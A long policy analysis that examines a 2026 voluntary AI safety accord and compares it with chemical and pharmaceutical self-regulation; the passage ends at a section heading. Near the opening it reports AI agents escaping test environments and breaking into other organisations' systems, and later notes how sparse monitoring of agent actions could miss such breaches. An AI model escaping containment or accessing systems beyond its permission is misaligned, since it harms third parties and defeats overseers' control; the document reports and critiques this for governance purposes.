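In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. Duball writes that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. The plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer-crime law and argue that the company can't defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

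Other signatories had similar trouble. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

People inside the industry were also asking for a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted countries to build those tools together, partly because many people believe an American pause would give China an advantage. Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

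The companies had largely accepted outside testing by then. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in July that all the frontier developers now agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reports that officials who publicly resisted regulation admitted privately that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

Voters were also worried about AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away, on 3 November. Three-quarters of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. Voters from both parties were also fighting new data centres in their towns.

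Congress had a more specific proposal. On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. One senator's objection doesn't show how a full vote would have gone, but the prospects for a law seemed little better in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

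The bargaining models predict a weak pledge when a law is this unlikely. But the companies had another reason to keep the president happy. In June, without help from Congress, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The threat of similar action gave the companies a motive to sign a pledge, but not necessarily a demanding one.

### Four layers of controls and audits

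In Mascellino's account of the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories end by writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The fairest reading is that the six companies promised to set up these controls and audits themselves and advised everyone else to do the same.

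Webindia123's almost line-by-line account of the accord mentions no definition of a frontier model. The lack of one would matter for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips and might say that none of its own models qualify. It could also matter for the other companies, since OpenAI has already argued that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model.

**Internal controls.** The accord says each company should have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. Alignment here means whether the models behave as their developers intend. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

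The sentence about hacking is the most definite in the accord, and an outsider could plausibly say that another breach like the one at Hugging Face would violate it. The wording also leaves room for OpenAI to reply that it had promised to install controls and had done so, but they had failed. The rest of this layer sets no level of danger at which a company must act. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to withhold a model if no safeguard was enough, but a company could carefully monitor a dangerous model, release it, and still comply with this accord.

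Each company must "empower" an **internal team** to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The 2023 commitments used the same verb about trust and safety teams, and its meaning is no clearer here. The accord also does not specify whom the team reports to or what happens if the people running a launch disagree with the team.

Each company must partner with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An evaluator might try to get a model to help design a pathogen, while an auditor might check whether the company had run its own pathogen test on every model and kept the results. The company can apparently choose between the two.

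The phrase "as intended" weakens the audit further, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company intends to review 1 percent of its agents' actions, and the auditor confirms that it reviews that share, the auditor can report that the control is operating as intended. That report would still be accurate if the agents broke into another firm's servers through actions in the 99 percent that the company didn't review.

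An **independent board committee** must oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord doesn't define independence. Under stock exchange rules, an independent director is roughly one who has no job at the company and no significant business with it. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace even a director who meets that standard. The accord also doesn't give the committee power to stop a release.

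Company law may still give this layer more force than it appears to have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and a director who reads a damning safety audit and does nothing gives future plaintiffs good evidence. Such cases are hard to win, though, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people its product harmed.

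### What the accord leaves out of the audit model

The four layers closely resemble the checks on American public companies' accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm tests them again, and an independent audit committee of the board oversees all three. Companies had much of this system before 2001, when Enron, an energy company with badly misleading accounts, collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added the rules in the middle column below.

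| Question | Audits of company accounts | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the outside auditor? | The board's audit committee | Open |
| Who checks the auditor? | A public oversight board that can fine or bar it | Open |
| Who sees the result? | Anyone, in the annual report | The board committee; publication is open |
| What follows a bad result? | Investors find out and regulators can act; executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison | The company fixes the problem, with no deadline |

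An auditor under the accord could therefore find that a company's monitoring had been off for a month and report this to the board committee, and the company could still release its next model on schedule. Customers and officials might never learn about the lapse.

Auditors have pointed this out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and has the same kind of commercial interest as the auditor who wrote for Federal News Network. Enron is still a good reason to take both auditors seriously, since its own auditor was a famous firm with a lot to lose.

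### Who wrote the text

Basu, Mascellino and Webindia123 do not name a drafter. The text is written in the companies' voice ("our companies"), although Trump signed it too, and all the duties that Webindia123 describes fall on the companies. That would fit a draft by company lawyers, or by officials who wanted the companies to take responsibility for the promise.

The accord's resemblance to financial auditing suggests that someone familiar with corporate governance helped write it. That could be Jay Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American public companies, from 2017 to 2020. Trump put him in charge of AI policy within days of the signing. But every signatory's legal department is also familiar with corporate governance, and nobody has shown that Clayton wrote any of the accord.

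Basu calls the pact "deliberately light-touch", which implies that someone chose the loose wording but doesn't show who. Warner's bill is better evidence that firmer terms were possible, because it included a specific number. Haste probably also played a part, since the companies signed before Trump had named anyone to oversee the agreement. On the day of the signing, he told reporters that he would name someone in the coming days and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

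### What each side said and what it gained

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as saying it was "almost like a constitution, in a way". That morning he had promised never to "stifle" AI's growth. Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

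Company leaders Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, Open Magazine reports. Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, however, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president, which Basu reads as treating the job as done.

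Amodei and Sacks described the same one-page accord differently, so its wording probably hides a disagreement. That disagreement has continued, and in November Sacks attacked Amodei's proposal for binding legislation.

Nobody at the White House said what had been traded, so the gains can only be inferred. The accord gave the administration something to show worried voters five weeks before an election. It needed no vote in Congress and gave officials no duty they could later fail to perform. More precise terms would have fit poorly with Trump's promise, made the same day, not to restrict the technology.

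The companies got a public statement from Trump ruling out restrictions, and his support for the rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which they badly wanted. Trump said that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to lower energy costs. Those promises might matter more to a town beside a data centre than anything in the accord, but Webindia123's account of the text does not include them.

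In return, the companies gave up little. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what they signed. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024, and Anthropic's policy provides for an external reviewer in some cases. For such companies, the accord might mean one new contract and a few extra board meetings a year. Meta and xAI, which assessors have usually ranked lower on safety, may have to do more, so the accord could raise the minimum standard even if it doesn't change what the leading companies do.

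The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Meetings between competitors carry antitrust risk, and the chatbot subscribers had filed their lawsuit 11 days earlier. Trump's signature would not protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Shared audit practices are much safer under antitrust law than a shared limit on releases, which may be one reason the accord has no such limit.

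### Critics and defenders

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. He expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting let the government appear to listen while keeping its view that regulation inhibits innovation.

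Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need to innovate, and added that companies innovate in safety too. This is a fair argument for leaving the choice of controls open, because a government that had specified monitoring methods in July might already have needed to change them. It is a weaker argument for leaving open who sees an audit, since publishing a summary wouldn't stop anyone from inventing a better safeguard.

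Sacks argued instead that existing laws would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The Hugging Face lawsuit supports both arguments. OpenAI may have to pay for what its agents did, and the prospect of paying should make other developers more careful, but the suit came after the attack. Liability is also inadequate for a disaster too large for the responsible company to pay for.

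The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They named no event that would trigger a law, and "may make sense" is weaker than the White House's language in 2023, when it called its commitments a bridge to government action. Defenders can still cite the sentence to argue that the accord is a trial run for a law, in which companies find out what a useful audit looks like before Congress requires one, but lawmakers will learn little from a trial run if they can't see the results.

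Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, which would solve this problem. An agency that received all six audits could compare them, notice if one auditor never found anything wrong, and learn which controls were worth writing into law. California had passed a law on audit standards that same month, according to The News International, so legislators there evidently thought the subject was ready for rules.

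Trump told reporters why he was leaving the work to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If he is right, the outside audits he had just endorsed will be hard to do well. He also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act if a company misled customers about its audits.

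### What has happened since

Carter (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head a new task force that included Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The NSA, one of the intelligence agencies Clayton leads, decides which models fall under the secret testing framework. Clayton now oversaw the accord but had no stated power to punish anyone under it.

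The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until the end of the year to form its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor, and faces no penalty for being late. Stan adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

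Under these dates, companies hire auditors before the standards are settled. A company could hire a firm on 30 December to check its controls and not decide until January what good controls are. Hiring early can help because an experienced auditor can warn a company that a standard is too loose to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be auditing its own work, one of the conflicts that Sarbanes-Oxley tried to remove from accounting.

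The companies were still hiring auditors in December, so there were probably no finished audits under the accord to publish. The deadline makes one part of the promise easy to check, because from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. If a company says it has hired an independent one, that claim is specific enough to be proved false.

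## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a self-regulation programme in which chemical companies promise to keep improving their safety and environmental records. It began in Canada in 1979 as a one-page statement of good intentions, about the length of the White House accord. Over the next 25 years it added detailed codes, a reporting system and eventually outside auditors. Researchers can test it unusually well because American law has required chemical plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belong to the programme.

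### Why competitors acted together

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, spread highly toxic dioxin over nearby towns. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most chemical companies had no part in either disaster, but the public blamed the whole industry. In *Responsible Care*, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) report that Dow Canada surveyed opinion around its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry. Even if Dow ran its plants perfectly, its reputation would therefore hardly improve beyond its own neighbourhood.

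Only about a dozen Canadian companies had signed the statement by 1983. Several others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it to define proper care after an accident. After Bhopal, the Canadian association made signing a condition of membership. It then wrote six codes with 152 requirements and sent the drafts to a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders that included environmental and labour advocates. The companies also hoped to avoid new regulation, since the federal government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances.

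The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Lenox notes that one of the association's stated reasons for adopting the programme was to avoid costly government intervention.

### What the members promised

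American members accepted ten guiding principles, such as operating plants "in a manner that protects the environment", and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, chemical process safety, employee health, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means looking after a chemical once it has left the plant.

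King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes described activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning its production line or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first companies had no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the scores knew how any single company was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began telling one of its committees which companies were behind. Staff then contacted those companies and offered help. A board member described the approach in 1998 as a "velvet glove, but no iron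 fist". The approach was gentle partly because of antitrust law.

Related associations were stricter with their members, so the American manufacturers probably could have done more.

| | American manufacturers | Canadian manufacturers | American chemical distributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by people outside the company | Optional from 1994; about half of members had used them by July 2000 | Introduced for all members in 1994, later repeated every three years | Required on site from 1998 |
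| Members forced out | None, according to the association, though some reportedly resigned under pressure | One, for neglecting public outreach | Three in 1995 and nine more for refusing the on-site checks |

The distributors were stricter because of pressure from their suppliers. The manufacturers' own code told them to check how distributors handled their chemicals, so a distributor with ten suppliers might face ten different audits. The distributors preferred a single audit that every supplier would accept. They also knew that a manufacturer could stop doing business with them, which is a heavier penalty than losing trade association benefits such as a newsletter. Nash also describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized manufacturers, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. The study found much more variation inside the plants, where some companies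 had done little except document their existing practices.

### How King and Lenox tested the programme

King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using a sample of 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database to which plants must report. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger instead of simply adding up the pounds, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They based the weights on the size of the accidental spill that triggers emergency rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the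 alcohol.

They also had to allow for a plant's size and products, since a large fibre plant will emit more than a small industrial gas plant however well its managers run it. For each line of business in each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

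Larger firms were more likely to join, as were firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names. To measure fame, King and Lenox asked business students which companies they recognised. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, both those in dirty lines of business and those that polluted more than others in the same line.

After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 0.045 standard deviations a year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over six years. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but an effect is hard to detect this way because the comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox call the evidence for slower improvement weak, and are more confident that membership did not speed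 up improvement.

A second comparison supports these results. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. This difference remained when each firm was compared only with itself. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

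The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have advertised large reductions by its members. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably did not cause them. Nobody can yet run the same test on the White House AI commitments because there are no comparable figures for companies that never signed.

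### Why poor performers join

In economics, **adverse selection** is the tendency of the worst candidates to be the keenest to join. It arises in voluntary programmes when all members get the same badge and outsiders can't tell which of them deserve it.

Suppose membership costs a company $1 million a year in dues and paperwork. It saves a heavy polluter $3 million in trouble with neighbours, regulators and courts, but saves a clean company only $500,000, because the clean company had little trouble to begin with. The clean company would lose $500,000 by joining, so it stays out. Cleaning up would cost the polluter another $4 million. The polluter would therefore lose $2 million if it joined and cleaned up, but it gains $2 million if it joins and changes nothing, so it does the latter.

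If the association inspected its members and expelled those that fell short of its standards, the polluter would stay out too. The badge would then show that a company met the standards, and the clean company might want it. But the association would first have to give up the polluter's dues. Nash writes that trade associations worry constantly about keeping members, which helps explain why so few of them do this.

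Some members joined for reasons other than protection from scrutiny. A company like DuPont is such a large part of the industry that it gains from a better collective reputation even if smaller firms free ride on its efforts. Such companies had good reason to found the programme and pay for it, and their presence made membership more useful to everyone else.

Responsible Care also seems to have given chemical companies some of the protection they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how far one chemical company's accident harmed others. The harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care began. Firms were getting this protection in years when King and Lenox could find no effect of the programme on their pollution. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox stressed that the programme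 had few costs and no means of enforcement.

### Whether members were different from the start

Members may have improved slowly because of the kind of firm that joined, rather than because of the programme. Dirty firms had more reason to join, since they had more lawsuits and protests to fear and more to learn from their competitors.

Starting out dirtier does not by itself explain the result. Dirty plants usually improve faster than clean ones, because they still have cheap ways to cut pollution and because a bad year, such as one with a large spill, tends to be followed by a more normal one. King and Lenox allowed for this by comparing firms with similar starting scores. But some firms may have joined because they expected their pollution to be unusually hard to cut, which their starting scores would not show.

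Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. A company joins with all its plants at once, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. If Dow faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it becomes more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant then joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They used conditions at a firm's other plants as instrumental variables to estimate how membership itself affected a plant's pollution. For the full sample, which includes firms with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

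The method may be unreliable if conditions in one state directly affect pollution in another, as they would if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks found no sign of this problem but can't rule it out.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals nearly four years of average reductions.

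Their earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, gave a much smaller figure. Member plants looked roughly 24 percent dirtier before any correction for who joined, but only about 5 percent dirtier after it, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An increase of 7 to 9 percent appeared only when they analysed certain blocks of years separately. The switch from pollution per employee to total pollution explains little of the difference between the draft and the published study, because the published figure per employee is 15.1 percent. The published study's larger sample may explain more.

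The estimate changed so much between versions that it is weak evidence that membership made plants dirtier. It is better evidence that membership did not make them cleaner, since even the most favourable end of the draft's range was a cut of only 2 percent. The rival explanation is also partly right, because the draft found that most of the raw gap between members and non-members came from who joined.

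If membership did raise pollution, the most likely reason is that it replaced real efforts to reduce it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that managers may have felt they had already done their part. In the draft, the increases were largest at cleaner plants, while a few of the dirtiest plants improved, perhaps because they learned from better ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that if all 884 non-member plants had joined in 1999, 377 would clearly have become dirtier and 17 cleaner.

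### The case for the programme

Only one of the six codes covered pollution, and an industry reacting to Bhopal may have cared more about explosions and leaks. The same two economists studied such accidents at 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Using a similar method, they reached a much more favourable result, finding that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent.

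The true effect could be a good deal smaller. When they instead matched member plants with non-member plants that had been about equally likely to join, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent from the same starting point. They also report a reduction of 5.75 per 100 in accidents related to process safety or the codes. This is larger than the reduction in accidents of all kinds, which is hard to explain if both estimates cover the same plants. Still, both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

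The contrast with pollution makes sense. A company that blows up its own plant loses the plant, and may also lose workers and have to pay damages, so it wants to know how its competitors prevent explosions. It bears much less of the harm when it steadily releases a toxic gas within legal limits. A programme without penalties can spread useful knowledge among firms that already want to use it, but it has little influence on a firm that would rather save the money.

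Supporters can also point to Canada, where members cut their emissions of pollutants other than carbon dioxide by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while increasing production. Moffet and colleagues credit the programme with spreading the cuts beyond a few leading firms. Chief executives met every quarter to compare progress, and large companies helped small ones install controls. But legal limits and government programmes also contributed, and the 63 percent figure has no comparison group. In 1995, one member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental law.

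### What outside auditors changed

The American association announced a reform in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by then many companies no longer saw the programme as a way to stand out. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited outside firm to audit its headquarters and plants. The first audits were due by the end of 2007, and members had to repeat them every three years. The association also began to publish environmental information about individual members.

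Critics had asked for this remedy, but the final version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), found no statistically discernible effect on pollution. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in pollution at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, applied the same approach to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

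These results don't prove that the audits were useless. A modest benefit could be lost in figures that vary this much from year to year, and the accident rate may already have fallen before the auditors arrived. But the auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, and no rule set a minimum for those goals. A plant could therefore pass with the same emissions as before. The audits in the White House accord have a similar weakness.

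The association's president, Chris Jahn, called 2023 the members' safest year yet, with 0.64 recordable injuries per 100 workers, in 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*. Injury and illness rates had fallen by 17 percent since 2017 and by 16 percent since 2022, so nearly all the improvement came in a single year. Without figures for similar companies outside the association, nobody can tell how much of the improvement the programme caused.

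### What happened to the demand for law

Responsible Care did not stop Congress from regulating the industry. The Bhopal disaster led to the 1986 law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, and in 1990 Congress required plants to prepare for accidental releases. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Lawmakers might have regulated more without the programme, but they did not treat it as a substitute for regulation.

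The industry used the programme to argue against regulation. The Canadian association had long said that voluntary programmes needed a government "willing to actually regulate". Yet Moffet and colleagues report that it increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and that it lobbied against stronger powers in the country's main environmental law. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency complained in 1993 that the American association attacked regulations while running a programme that promised to help create responsible ones.

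Plant security is the clearest case of a voluntary code competing directly with a proposed law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed requiring chemical plants to assess their weaknesses and consider safer processes. The association added a Security Code to Responsible Care in June 2002. A Senate committee approved Corzine's bill unanimously the next month, but the industry opposed it and it never became law. Opponents could cite the code in arguing against the bill, but they were influential enough that the bill might have failed without it.

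By the time Congress acted in 2006, the association supported federal rules that would also bind non-members. The new law let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for high-risk plants, but the department could not require any particular security measure. It could also accept a private security programme in place of a plant's own plan. The law lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. Members still had to follow the association's Security Code, but plants outside the association had no equivalent duty.

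The law on chemicals themselves changed even more slowly. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without testing, and in 1991 a court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban. Congress did not rewrite the act until 2016. The act was weak long before Responsible Care began, so the programme can explain at most part of the delay.

The association endorsed reform in 2009. By then several states were restricting chemicals one at a time, the European Union had passed a much stricter law, and some retailers were refusing to stock certain products. The 2016 reform gave the Environmental Protection Agency deadlines for assessing existing chemicals and limited the states' power to add restrictions. Those states had been unwilling to leave the matter to the industry even after twenty years of Responsible Care, and their laws gave chemical companies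 a reason to want a federal law.

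## Pharmaceuticals: industry codes on drug promotion

Governments decide by law which medicines a company may sell, but many leave much of the control over marketing to the industry. To sell a new drug in Britain, a company must give its trial results to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and selling without a licence is a crime. Once the company has a licence, its advertisements, sales visits and sponsored dinners fall under a code of practice that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) first issued in 1958, ten years before Parliament passed the Medicines Act.

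The licence makes the code much easier to apply. When the regulator licenses a drug, it also approves a summary of the drug's uses, doses and risks, so anyone can compare an advertisement with that summary. In July 2026, for example, the PMCPA, the industry's complaints body, found that AGB Pharma had left fertility information out of its prescribing information for a melatonin medicine (*Press release 28 July 2026*, 2026). AI has no equivalent, because developers write their own model cards and no regulator approves them.

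Some of the code's rules are very exact. GRIP's *PMCPA rules AstraZeneca UK responsible for employee’s social media activity* reports that the company broke seven clauses when an employee clicked "like" on another organisation's LinkedIn post. Clause 2, by contrast, forbids anything likely to bring discredit on the industry or reduce confidence in it. This is about as vague as "robust controls", but the complaints body has applied it to hundreds of companies' actions and publishes its decisions, so companies can find out what it means.

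### From a complaint to a sanction

The complaints body is the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA). The ABPI set it up in 1993 to work independently of the association's leadership from day to day, as Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, explain. PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* describes the current procedure:

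1. Anyone can complain. Doctors and members of the public pay nothing, while a drug company pays a charge if its complaint fails and normally has to try to settle with its rival first.
2. A case manager decides whether the complaint has enough evidence behind it. Of the 262 complaints in 2025, 70 did not concern a drug company, and 100 of the other 192 went ahead.
3. The company replies, and at least two members of a panel rule on the evidence from both sides. The complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not.
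4. Either side can appeal to a board on which independent members must outnumber industry executives. The ABPI appoints them all, but consults the MHRA about the independent ones.
5. A company in breach promises in writing to stop and to avoid similar breaches. It also pays a charge for each "matter", meaning each separate allegation.
6. The PMCPA publishes a report on the case. If the company broke Clause 2, the PMCPA also advertises the ruling in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press.
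7. In the worst cases, the appeal board can order an audit, a corrective statement or a public reprimand. It can also report the company to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it.

An ABPI member pays £5,000 per matter if it accepts a ruling against it and £13,000 if it appeals and loses. It also pays £4,000 towards the advertisement for a Clause 2 breach and up to £40,000 for an audit. PMCPA's *Administrative charges* states that the charges per matter "are not fines". They help fund the complaints system and supplied £1.64 million of its £3.06 million income in 2025.

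If a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's authority, the PMCPA refers the complaint to the MHRA, the government regulator, which can enforce the Human Medicines Regulations 2012. In 2025 the MHRA took up a case about an incentive that YM Pharma Group was offering to the public, and the company told the agency that it had acted to withdraw the promotion (MHRA's *Promotion of a medicinal product to the public by YM Pharma Group* (2025)). The arrangement is therefore a form of co-regulation, although the industry writes the code and hears most of the cases.

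Sweden divides the work similarly. Its medicines regulator has a legal duty to enforce the rules on promotion but has in effect delegated it to the industry association, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*.

### Nine years of rulings in Britain and Sweden

Zetterqvist and colleagues collected the complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012 in both countries. Only the Swedish figures include medicines sold without a prescription.

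| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Cases in breach as a share of complaints | 64% | 59% |
| Cases in breach that were serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from health professionals | 40% | 7% |
| Complaints from the government regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| Cases from the complaints body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
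| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales, 2009–2012 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Misleading claims were the most common breach in both countries. Takeda, for example, advertised its diabetes drug Actos in Britain as raising "no long-term cardio-vascular concerns", although the drug could cause heart failure and doctors were not supposed to give it to patients with a history of heart failure.

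Swedish companies had to send copies of their printed and online advertisements to a doctor the association had appointed to check them for breaches. This monitoring led to 430 cases. The British rules also called for active monitoring, but it led to only two cases in nine years.

Doctors and people inside the industry made many more complaints in Britain than in Sweden. Current and former employees made 45 of the British complaints and none of the Swedish ones, perhaps partly because the PMCPA keeps complainants' names confidential. Employees and guests can report things that don't appear in an advertisement. Bayer, for instance, invited British health professionals to a 75-minute meeting about erectile dysfunction, followed by a champagne reception and a gourmet dinner. None of Sweden's serious rulings concerned gifts or hospitality. Swedish companies may have behaved better in this respect,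 or their violations may have gone undetected, since a doctor reading advertisements would not have found out about such a dinner.

Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude from the number of breaches that self-regulation did too little to deter misconduct. The number alone is weak evidence, because a complaints body that never looked for breaches would record none. The 64 percent figure also does not mean that most British drug advertising was misleading, since people complain about the advertisements that look worst.

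The repeat breaches are better evidence, because a company could not blame vague rules once the complaints body had told it what to stop. Seven companies each committed more than ten serious breaches across the two countries, led by Pfizer with 19 and Bayer with 16. In 33 British cases, a company broke the promise it had made after an earlier ruling. In Sweden, Bayer kept exaggerating how quickly its impotence drug Levitra worked despite three rulings against it.

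Breaches in Sweden fell by 23 percent over the period, but the number of advertisements and other items that companies submitted fell faster, from 4,693 to 2,715 a year. Breaches per item therefore rose by about a third. Total breaches may have fallen only because companies were advertising less.

### A suspension, a departure and a reprimand

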